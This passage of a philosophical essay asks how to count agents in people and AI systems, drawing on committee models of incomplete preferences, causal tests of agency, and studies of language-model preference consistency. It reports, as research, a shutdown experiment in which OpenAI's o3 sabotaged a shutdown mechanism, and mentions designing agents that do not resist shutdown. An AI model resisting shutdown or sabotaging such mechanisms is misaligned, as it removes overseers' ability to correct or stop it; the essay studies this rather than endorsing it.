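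Eyster and colleagues prove that an observer with enough data about choices of this type could work out both Bob's real utility function and the others he is prepared to adopt. This is possible because their theory specifies the role of each function. The result is useful for recovering several utility functions from choices, but the theory assumes that they all belong to one person who is making excuses.

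### A committee with a veto

Incomplete preferences suggest another way to find several agents. Imagine a committee of two that has a plain pizza and will swap it for another only if both members gain:

| | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |

If someone offers pepperoni first, both members accept it. The first member then vetoes a switch to mushroom, so they keep pepperoni. If mushroom comes first, they accept it, and the second member vetoes a switch to pepperoni, so they keep mushroom. The committee's choices are *path-dependent*, which means that its final pizza depends partly on the order of the offers.

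Nobody can exploit this committee the way the dealer exploited the stamp collector. Every swap makes both members better off, even after any fee, so no series of swaps can return the committee to plain pizza or leave either member worse off than at the start.

The committee is not indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, either. Suppose adding olives to the mushroom pizza makes it worth 0.1 more to each member. The committee would swap plain mushroom for mushroom with olives, but it would still refuse to give up pepperoni for either, much like the person who could not rank the pyramids against the panda.

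In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used committees like this to argue for sub-agents. Economists and AI researchers often argue that a system must either waste resources or act as if it maximised a single utility function. Wentworth replied that a committee need do neither. Evolution and market competition tend to eliminate wasteful systems, but there is no reason for them to eliminate path-dependent ones. His main real example is a financial market. Traders have different aims and their wealth changes over time, so the same prices can lead to different trades depending on who has become rich.

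Wentworth also argued that a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. Each member ranks the options, and the committee prefers one option to another exactly when every member ranks it higher. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the *order dimension* of the preferences. Since human behaviour is strongly path-dependent, he proposed that people approximate committees of sub-agents. He predicted that a complete brain scan would be more likely to reveal several goal-seeking systems negotiating with one another than a single one.

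Wentworth left uncertainty aside. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had proved a theorem about incomplete preferences between gambles in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). They drop the assumption that a person can rank every pair of gambles but keep the other standard assumptions, chiefly that her preferences are transitive, are continuous, and do not change when she mixes both gambles with the same third one. They show that there is then a set of utility functions, *U*, such that for any gambles p and q:

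p is at least as good as q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q, for every u in *U*.

This *multi-utility theorem* makes the committee model more credible, but it does not determine how many members the committee has. We could add a third member to the pizza committee whose utility is always the average of the other two, so that she values the pizzas at 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Whenever the first two members both gain, so does she, so her vote never changes a decision. We could add a hundred more members in the same way. The order dimension avoids this problem by taking the smallest committee, but we would be choosing that number only for its simplicity, because a larger committee would fit the same behaviour just as well.

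### Whether the committee would strike a deal

Wentworth later changed his mind about part of this after discussions with Nate Soares, another researcher on AI alignment. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a committee with a veto can miss out on gains, so its members have a reason to sign a contract that makes its preferences more complete. Their example has five pizzas, of which three matter here:

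| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance that John will allow the first swap and David the second.

Whether this helps both of them depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom a third of the time and anchovy two-thirds of the time, and then get one offer, to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. With their vetoes in place, they keep what they have, which is worth an average of 7/3 to David and 4/3 to John. If both gave up their vetoes, John would do better but David would still average 7/3, so he has no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for John to give up his veto and David to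 give up his only when a coin lands heads. They then get anchovy two-thirds of the time, as they did with both vetoes, but pepperoni instead of mushroom the other third, which raises David's average to 8/3 and John's to 5/3.

They argue that similar gains are available whenever a system prefers B to A but cannot rank C against either of them. A system without such a gap already acts like a maximiser of one utility function, except that it may decline to swap between equally good options. The committee choosing among plain, pepperoni and mushroom pizza has no such gap until an option with olives is added.

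The argument matters for AI because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design an AI agent that does not resist being shut down. If agents tend to complete their preferences, such an agent might eventually start to resist.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two men may find no contract that appeals to both unless they roughly agree about which offers are likely, and that bargaining could break down. They also acknowledge that the members behave inconsistently, since they think about future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they trade. They reply that this can still make sense if a designer or evolution adjusts the preferences beforehand. One could add that making and enforcing contracts may take more effort than a small gain in pizza is worth.

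A defender of incomplete preferences can also reply that a single agent with both utilities has nobody to sign a contract with, but can get the same gain by planning. Before any offers arrive, she can decide to accept anchovy if she has mushroom, and to toss a coin if she has anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. She prefers the resulting odds by both utilities. Even after carrying out the plan, she need not have decided whether anchovy is better than mushroom. This reply is good for an agent who can foresee the offers, but weaker for one that takes each trade as it comes, which is the kind Wentworth and Lorell mostly have in mind.

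The outcome of this dispute matters little for counting agents. If John and David sign a contract that permanently removes both vetoes, together they will rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as one consistent person might. An observer who saw only their later choices would count one agent, although there are still two people.

### The same choices from different mechanisms

When several utility functions represent a system's choices, they summarise its past behaviour and let us predict, for example, that the pizza committee will turn down any swap that lowers either score. But they don't show how the system arrives at its choices.

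Suppose a couple share a phone contract and change it only if both agree. He cares only about the price and she cares only about the coverage. A simple program that accepts a new deal only if it is cheaper and has better coverage would make exactly the same choices. We can represent both the couple and the program by two utility functions, but only the couple contains two agents. Each partner has beliefs, can think of new ways to get what they want, and could try to persuade the other, whereas the program's two parts only compare price and coverage.

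Wentworth's inference from path-dependence to sub-agents in people has the same problem. Someone may stay with pepperoni because one of her sub-agents vetoes mushroom, but she may also have grown used to pepperoni, dislike change, or not have had time to work out which she prefers. Each explanation predicts that what she has now will affect what she accepts next.

Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* draws on a theory that different brain systems send competing "bids" for action to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select movements. In his example, a diner's hunger system wins control and inhibits her threat system until two velociraptors burst through the restaurant window. The threat system's bid then becomes much stronger, the hunger system loses control, and she runs. Sotala uses the same model to explain akrasia. When a person keeps checking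 her phone against her better judgement, some of her systems favour a change while others still support the habit.

This explanation is much more specific than the claim that two utility functions fit her behaviour, because it identifies where the competition takes place and how one side suppresses the other. Brain research could also show that it is wrong. But even if it is right, it mainly supports the existence of parts, which may not be agents. Sotala says he is simplifying drastically when he calls the phone habit a sub-agent that reacts to boredom, and such a habit would probably not meet List's conditions for an agent. The systems that plan ahead are better candidates. To find out whether they have their own goals and information, an experimenter would have to act on one of them and see what changed.

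## Testing for agents by changing what their actions bring about

A record of what a system did may not show whether it acted for the sake of the result. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a water pipe as well as a valve, but it isn't trying to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and let the water through. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

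*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A *policy* is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. To apply the definition, an experimenter changes what the system's actions bring about and checks whether its policy changes too.

### The mouse on the ice

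In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse has to choose before it finds out which.

If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, its chance is 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right, but so will a mouse with a habit of turning right. To tell them apart, the experimenter changes the two probabilities:

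| Chance of slipping | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

In the last row, the cheese is usually on the left, but the mouse should aim right because it will probably slip. A mouse that makes the better choice in all four rows is almost certainly choosing in order to get the cheese.

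The experimenter has to change the rule that produces the outcomes, not just one outcome. Suppose she runs the same trial every day, and the mouse learns only from earlier trials. If she moves the cheese to the left just once, the mouse can't know and will go right as usual, whatever it wants. If she puts the cheese on the left nine days out of ten from now on, the mouse can find out and adapt. Kenton and colleagues call the variables within a single trial *object-level* and the rules behind them *mechanisms*. Here, the object-level variables are the mouse's choice, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanisms are its policy, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

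The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese. To find out which of these the mouse values for its own sake, the experimenter breaks the links between its choice, its position and the cheese. If she hands out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Nothing in the model comes after getting the cheese, so the cheese counts as the goal.

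She also has to check that the mouse's choice is a real decision. She can make the floor so slippery that the mouse slides to a random side whatever it chooses. If it was choosing for the sake of the cheese, it should stop responding when she changes where the cheese usually is. If a reflex was turning it towards the smell, it might keep responding. This check assumes that an agent won't switch policies when it has nothing to gain from switching.

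### One agent or two

Kenton and colleagues use the same experiments to count agents. They attribute decisions to one agent if the decisions adapt to the same goal, and to different agents if the goals are unconnected.

They apply this to the *actor-critic* design, which is common in reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it). One component, the critic, scores each available action by predicting its reward. Another, the actor, tries to pick an action that the critic scores highly. The critic tries to be accurate, and its penalty is the squared difference between its score for the chosen action and the actual reward.

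Suppose that action A brings a reward of 10 and action B brings 4. The critic has learned to score them 10 and 4, and the actor has learned to take A. The experimenter then changes the environment so that A brings only 2:

- If she holds the critic's scores fixed, the actor keeps taking A, which still has the higher score.
- If she holds the actor's policy fixed, the critic lowers its score for A to 2, because leaving it at 10 would bring a penalty of 64.
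- If she lets both adapt, the critic lowers its score for A, and the actor then switches to B.

The critic responds directly to the change in the environment, while the actor responds to it only through the critic. Each adapts to its own goal, so the procedure identifies two agents.

However, if the experimenter's model includes only the action, its effect on the environment and the reward, she will find one agent that acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. But they reject a model in which the critic is an agent and the actor is not, because it wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward.

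The procedure finds too few agents when several share a goal. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a robot helps a human get what she wants but has to infer her preferences from what she does. Because all their decisions serve the same goal, the procedure treats the human and the robot as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is a mistake. The access test would do better here, because the human knows her preferences and the robot does not.

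The test can also count too many agents, because Kenton and colleagues assume that decisions belong to separate agents if someone could reason about them independently. For example, if a woman plays chess by post and grows tomatoes, her chess moves don't depend on what makes tomatoes grow, and her watering doesn't depend on what wins games. A model containing only these decisions and their results would count her as two agents. Adding her decision about how to divide her Saturday between the two activities would fix this, since that decision responds to both goals.

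### Changing what half a smoker wants

We can try the same method on the smoker as a thought experiment. Suppose that at breakfast she can pay to lock her cigarettes away until the next day, and that she will smoke them in the evening if she hasn't. She may be one agent who weighs pleasure against health, or there may be two agents, one that cares only about her health and controls the lock, and another that cares only about nicotine and does the smoking.

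Suppose an evening's smoking gives her $6 worth of pleasure, all from the nicotine, and does $7 worth of damage to her health. A single agent who weighed both at breakfast would pay up to $1 for the lock, since it would prevent $7 worth of damage but take away $6 worth of pleasure. An agent that cared only about her health would pay up to $7. Now the experimenter takes the nicotine out of the cigarettes, tells the smoker, and somehow makes sure that she will still smoke any she doesn't lock away. The single agent should now pay up to $7, because locking the box no longer takes away any pleasure. The health agent should still pay up to $7. So if the smoker offers more for the lock after the change, this is evidence against a separate health agent.

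The experimenter could also make the cigarettes harmless and see whether the smoker goes to more trouble to buy them. This test is weaker because even a single agent who discounts the future steeply may give the damage so little weight in the evening that removing it hardly changes what she does.

If the smoker offers the same amount for the lock after the experimenter removes the nicotine, there may be a separate health agent. But she may also have forgotten about the change or not believed it. The experimenter would have to check what she believed at breakfast, for example by asking her whether the cigarettes contained nicotine.

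Keeping her smoking fixed would be harder. In real life, she would probably stop smoking cigarettes that gave her no pleasure, and she would then have no reason to pay for the lock, whether she was one agent or two. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar problem with two mice competing for cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. Two agents in one person could be equally hard to study separately.

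The method also doesn't measure how much weight each goal has. A smoker who resolves at breakfast to quit and gives in after dinner may care about pleasure and health on both occasions, but weigh them differently. Both decisions respond to both goals, so the method would count one agent. That seems right for her, but the method would also wrongly count a couple as one agent if they both cared about the price and coverage of their phone contract but disagreed about which mattered more.

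Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure is correct assumes that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change. The proof therefore doesn't cover the stamp collector with circular preferences, who has no consistent ranking to act on. This makes the procedure better at separating agents with different goals than at recognising one agent whose preferences are inconsistent.

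### Frozen policies

An ordinary thermostat fails the causal test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent, but that the thermostat alone is not one.

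They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and would change only if someone retrained the program. So the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not.

A language model's weights are usually frozen too, but the model can still respond to a description of a new situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square. It picked up a key in all 100 attempts when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17 percent of attempts when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. So it mostly treated the key as a means to reach the goal.

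The model still tended to go for the useless key. In the maze without a door, 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in about 67 percent of attempts. This isn't good evidence of a sub-agent that wants keys, because a single system that had learned to associate keys with progress might do the same. The researchers could test the association further by making the key harmful and checking whether the model then avoided it.

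It is debatable whether the model's policy changed when the door disappeared. We could say that the model adapted because removing the door changed what picking up the key would achieve. We could also say that the model has one fixed policy for turning text into moves, and the researchers gave it different text. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether any system counts as adaptive depends on which changes in its behaviour we decide to treat as adaptation.

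### Predicting behaviour without changing the world

Philosophers call Dennett's test of useful predictions the *intentional stance*. Laurent Orseau and colleagues offered a more exact version in 2018. Kenton and colleagues describe it as saying that a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by stating what it is trying to achieve. They object that a single choice between left and right is too short to describe more briefly. This version is also based only on what a system actually does, so we could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The causal test avoids both problems, but it works only if the experimenter can intervene.

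In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use the intentional stance to measure how goal-directed a system is. They calculate how much better we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can tell where the cheese is. It scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, if it always goes towards the cheese, and 0.19 if it does so 80 percent of the time. But a goal that predicts behaviour well in one environment may fail in another, and they suggest that testing a system under interventions might help to tell its true goals from spurious ones.

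A system may also fail to adapt because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using imprecise measurements of each block's height. Suppose picking blocks at random would give a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's measuring skills would give 17 cm. If the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, it gains 1.5 of the possible 2 cm and scores 0.75. Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Newer models may do better, but it is still useful to compare a model's result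 with what its skills allow, because otherwise an experimenter could mistake a weak ability for the absence of a goal.

### Choosing the variables

The result of the causal test depends on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the investigator leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if she leaves out the reading instead.

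The result also depends on which variables the investigator labels as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the causal definition includes no criterion for what makes a variable a mechanism. We can describe the same mouse with or without these labels, and Kenton's procedure finds an agent only when they are present. The investigator can often justify a label by identifying which facts change within a trial and which stay the same across many trials, though this depends on what she counts as a trial.

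Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can tell some of these goals apart by replacing the cheese with bread or feeding the mouse beforehand. She can't test every description, but to show that two parts of a person have different goals, she may only need to find a change that affects one part's behaviour and not the other's.

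Abel and colleagues go further and say that agency is always relative to a *reference frame*. A frame includes where we draw the system's boundary, which causal variables we use, and what we count as a meaningful goal or as adaptation. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Once an investigator has chosen her variables and how to change them, she cannot choose how the mouse will respond. She can also compare models by how well they predict what happens next, and Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame.

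A model of the smoker that includes only whether she smokes could reveal at most one agent, while a model that treats locking the box and buying cigarettes as separate decisions could reveal two. The more detailed model is worth using if it correctly predicts something the simpler one leaves out, such as how much she will pay for the lock after the nicotine is gone.

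## Applying Plato's conditions to a language model

Plato's principle of opposites limits what *the same thing* can do or undergo. When we apply it to a thirsty person, we already know which thing we are asking about. With a language model, we have to choose which thing to ask about, and a conflict that seems real under one choice may disappear under another.

### Weights, instances, personas and systems

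Plato's conditions could apply to at least four things: the model's weights, a single instance running on them, a *persona*, and a system of several instances. The weights do nothing until a computer runs them. A persona is a character the model can produce in its text, such as a patient tutor or a pirate. Instances form a system when, for example, one writes a computer program and another checks it.

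In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people are talking to a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or a copy on particular hardware. He calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. His view fits the way companies run their models, since even one conversation can move between many chips around the world, as Arbel and colleagues point out. An instance is close to what Chalmers has in mind because it has its own conversation.

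Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations with language models and neglects phenomenology, or what experience is like from the inside. This objection matters less for counting agents, since an agent needs goals and information but perhaps not experience.

Suppose two students are preparing for a debate about banning smoking in parks. At the same moment, one asks a model for the case in favour and the other asks it for the case against. The same weights produce both speeches, but the weights alone don't argue for anything, just as a score isn't both fast and slow when two pianists play from it at different speeds at the same time. One instance argues for the ban and another argues against it. By Plato's principle they must be two things, which we already knew. The principle doesn't tell us whether either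 instance has parts, because neither is doing opposites.

A single instance can also write both sides, for example as a dialogue between a smoker and her doctor. The characters disagree, but a novelist who writes such a scene is still one agent, so the dialogue alone is no reason to divide the instance. Conversely, one persona can appear in thousands of instances. The same friendly assistant can seem to help both students, just as two actors can play Hamlet on the same night and be at different points in the play.

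### Swarms, copies and mixed teams

Opposites are easy to find in a system of several instances. For example, one instance may recommend a change to a program while another rejects it. The system obviously has parts, but it is hard to decide how many agents it contains.

Arbel and colleagues describe several cases that make this hard. In a swarm, like the assistant with its seventeen copies, each copy works on its own part of the task. In a mixed team, models from different companies cooperate so closely that the company names are a poor guide to which agent is pursuing which goal. An AI agent can also change gradually, as its developer updates the weights, someone edits its instructions and new conversations replace old ones, until nothing of the original is left. And people may copy only an agent's weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far, so two copies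 may inherit different amounts of the original's memory.

Arbel and colleagues count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Then punishing one achieves nothing if the other gets what she wants, and Arbel and colleagues say the law should treat the pair as a single agent.

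That rule is sensible for deciding whom to punish but less convincing for counting agents. Even twins who share every goal may know different things, and one may have to phone the other to find out where the money is. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues similarly miscounted a human and the robot helping her as one agent.

It is also hard to establish that two instances share a goal, because some goals are *indexical*, meaning that they are achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro does not achieve her goal when her friend climbs it. Similarly, two instances that both have the goal "I help this user" could have different goals, since each goal would be achieved only if that particular instance helped the user.

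Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers instructed it to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The experiment is some evidence for that, but a warning about a last copy also resembles many stories in which a machine fights to survive, and a model could have learned the pattern from those.

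Arbel and colleagues' proposal does not require deciding in advance how many agents there are. They would create a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. Its AI managers would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, which would give them a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals.

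If this worked, the law would have something it could usefully punish. But it would create units rather than discover existing ones. Human companies face much the same pressures, and some of their sales managers still pursue their own aims.

### Separate samples and a single probability

Suppose a developer sends a model the same request ten times, and it complies six times and refuses four times. The attempts happen at different times, so Plato's condition about time isn't met. Each attempt is also a separate instance, because it starts without any memory of the others. Unlike a person who says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, the model hasn't changed its mind between answers, because a different instance gave each one.

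When one instance writes reasoning that argues both ways, the arguments also come in sequence, like the Stoics' rapid changes of mind. But the earlier sentences remain in the text, and the model uses them to calculate what comes next, so an argument for complying can still influence the calculation while the model is writing an argument for refusing. Even so, the model can have both arguments available without having two opposed desires, just as a judge can read notes on each side's case without wanting both sides to win.

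A single step matches Plato's conditions more closely. Suppose that, just before the model begins its answer, openings that lead to compliance have a total probability of 60 percent and openings that lead to refusal have a total probability of 40 percent. Here one instance is responding to one request at one moment.

Even so, the two figures belong to a single set of probabilities, and the 40 percent follows from the 60 percent, so they are not opposite states. We wouldn't say that a forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain has one part that believes in rain and another that believes in sunshine. The developer can also make the split disappear from the model's behaviour without changing the weights. If she sets the sampling *temperature* to zero, the program picks the most probable next piece of text every time and the model gives the same answer in almost every run, but it would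 be odd if changing this setting removed a second agent.

The 60/40 split could still be a sign of conflict, with separate mechanisms pushing the calculation in different directions, but it could also have other causes. The model may lack information about the request. Someone who asks how to open a locked door may be a tenant who has lost her key or a burglar. The training examples may also have been inconsistent, with similar requests answered in some and refused in others. The developer can test for missing information by adding details to the request. If the probability of complying rises to 95 percent when the user proves that she is the tenant, and falls to 2 percent when she mentions that the neighbours are away, the model was mostly uncertain about why she was asking. If the split barely changes, the developer would have to look inside the network to find out whether it contains opposing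 mechanisms.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measures this kind of variation by dividing a model's errors into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

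The definition is easiest to see with squared errors. Suppose a model should refuse a request, and we score a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0. If it complies with probability c, its average score is 1 − c, so the squared bias is c². The variance is c(1 − c), and the two add up to c, the total error.

| How often it wrongly complies | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
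| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The last row shows that a very reliable model can still have high error-incoherence, because the measure describes only what the model's few mistakes are like.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general knowledge questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest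 ones.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that don't reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. Their results count against the idea that these models' mistakes mostly come from an agent with a fixed wrong goal. They are weaker evidence that there is no stable goal, because an agent can have a stable goal and pursue it unreliably, like a darts player whose throws scatter around the bullseye. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim at sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

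The measure also cannot show how many agents there are. Two agents with opposite policies that took turns at random, with one acting 60 percent of the time, would produce exactly the scores in the second row of the table, and so would a single agent that chose between those policies by tossing a weighted coin.

### A ranking that many instances share

A model's preferences may be steadier than its errors. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented the options in both orders and typically put each question to a model ten times.

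They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average, μ, with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the averages, relative to the combined spread, into a probability. If the combined spread is 1, a gap of 0.25 gives a probability of about 60 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 98 percent. On this account, a 60/40 split comes from one ranking with some noise.

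The utilities matched larger models' choices more closely. In the largest models, the probability of a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent if each choice were made by coin toss. The rankings stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or placed the questions in the middle of long software logs. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

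Of all the evidence here, this fits a single agent best. The answers came from separate instances that could not communicate, yet mostly agreed on one ranking. But a shop's price list also ranks its items without circles, and it isn't an agent. A committee with a stable majority could also produce such a ranking.

Two preferences can also be worded identically but have different objects. If two instances both prefer "You receive a car" to some other outcome, each may take "you" to mean someone different. Their rankings would then match word for word even though their goals competed, as when two people each want the last seat on a train.

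### The same options in a different order

Mazeika and colleagues found reversals in close cases. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, so it chose the money in one order and the car in the other. If we describe the object as "the money or the car", GPT-4o seems to have opposite preferences.

The researchers argue that the model, when forced to choose, expresses indifference by answering "A" in both orders. When offered $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when offered $1,000, it took the car in both. Across many models, the utilities also predicted choices better when the researchers treated such cases as ties. This is a good reason not to infer two agents, one that prefers money and one that prefers cars.

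It is less clear that the model is indifferent. A researcher could test this by slightly improving one option, as with the pyramids and the panda, in this case by offering $3,100. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders, its preferences might be incomplete, or a habit of choosing the first option might outweigh small differences in value.

In other tests, order can matter a great deal. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compared the coding style that 13 models said they preferred with the style they chose when shown two pieces of code. The two often contradicted each other. When the researchers swapped the pieces of code, the models kept choosing the same position, so their consistency dropped sharply. This suggests that they were responding to position and had no stable preference about the code.

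*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between nearer and more distant outcomes. At some time horizons, most models gave nearly the same answers however the options were labeled, but the order of the options had more influence in the middle of the range. For the Claude models, the order effect was greatest at horizons of 20 to 50 years. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected others, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

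### A way to say "no preference"

The wording of a survey can have a similar effect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of a verbal answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries surveyed. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the shifts.

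They also asked the models to judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. When a model had to give its reasons before its rating, the ratings changed substantially for some cultural traits and hardly at all for others. This is compatible with one inconsistent agent, since a person might also judge a letter differently after having to explain her reasons. The survey results are harder to explain as one agent's inconsistency, because a person's attitude to religion should not depend on whether "very important" is listed first or last. They are better evidence that the models had no stable attitude on many of the questions.

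Khan and colleagues then challenged the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

These results are compatible because "Which would you choose if you had to?" is a different question from "Do you prefer either?" A woman who thinks two charities are equally deserving but can give to only one may choose the one whose name she knows. GPT-4o could likewise have a slight bias towards some countries that affects its answer only when it has no neutral option. So we don't have to suppose that one part of it values lives equally while another part doesn't. But the neutral answers don't show that the bias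 is harmless, since a deployed model may have to choose without being able to abstain.

### The same question for a different purpose

Most of these experiments changed the form of a question, but Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task around it. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 15 countries on six traits, including "better vibes" and life expectancy. The models answered either with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model answered 126,000 questions, which covered 105 pairs of countries in both orders, on six traits and under five conditions, with 20 repetitions of each.

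For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, for a total of 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of them, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and the small Llama 8B model was the least, with 15. The task affected the models' choices far more than paraphrasing or temperature did.

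A second experiment used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The broad order of the categories stayed the same across contexts, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. For example, if a model's choices in a school essay implied that one life in one region was worth two in another, its choices in a news article might imply that it was worth about five.

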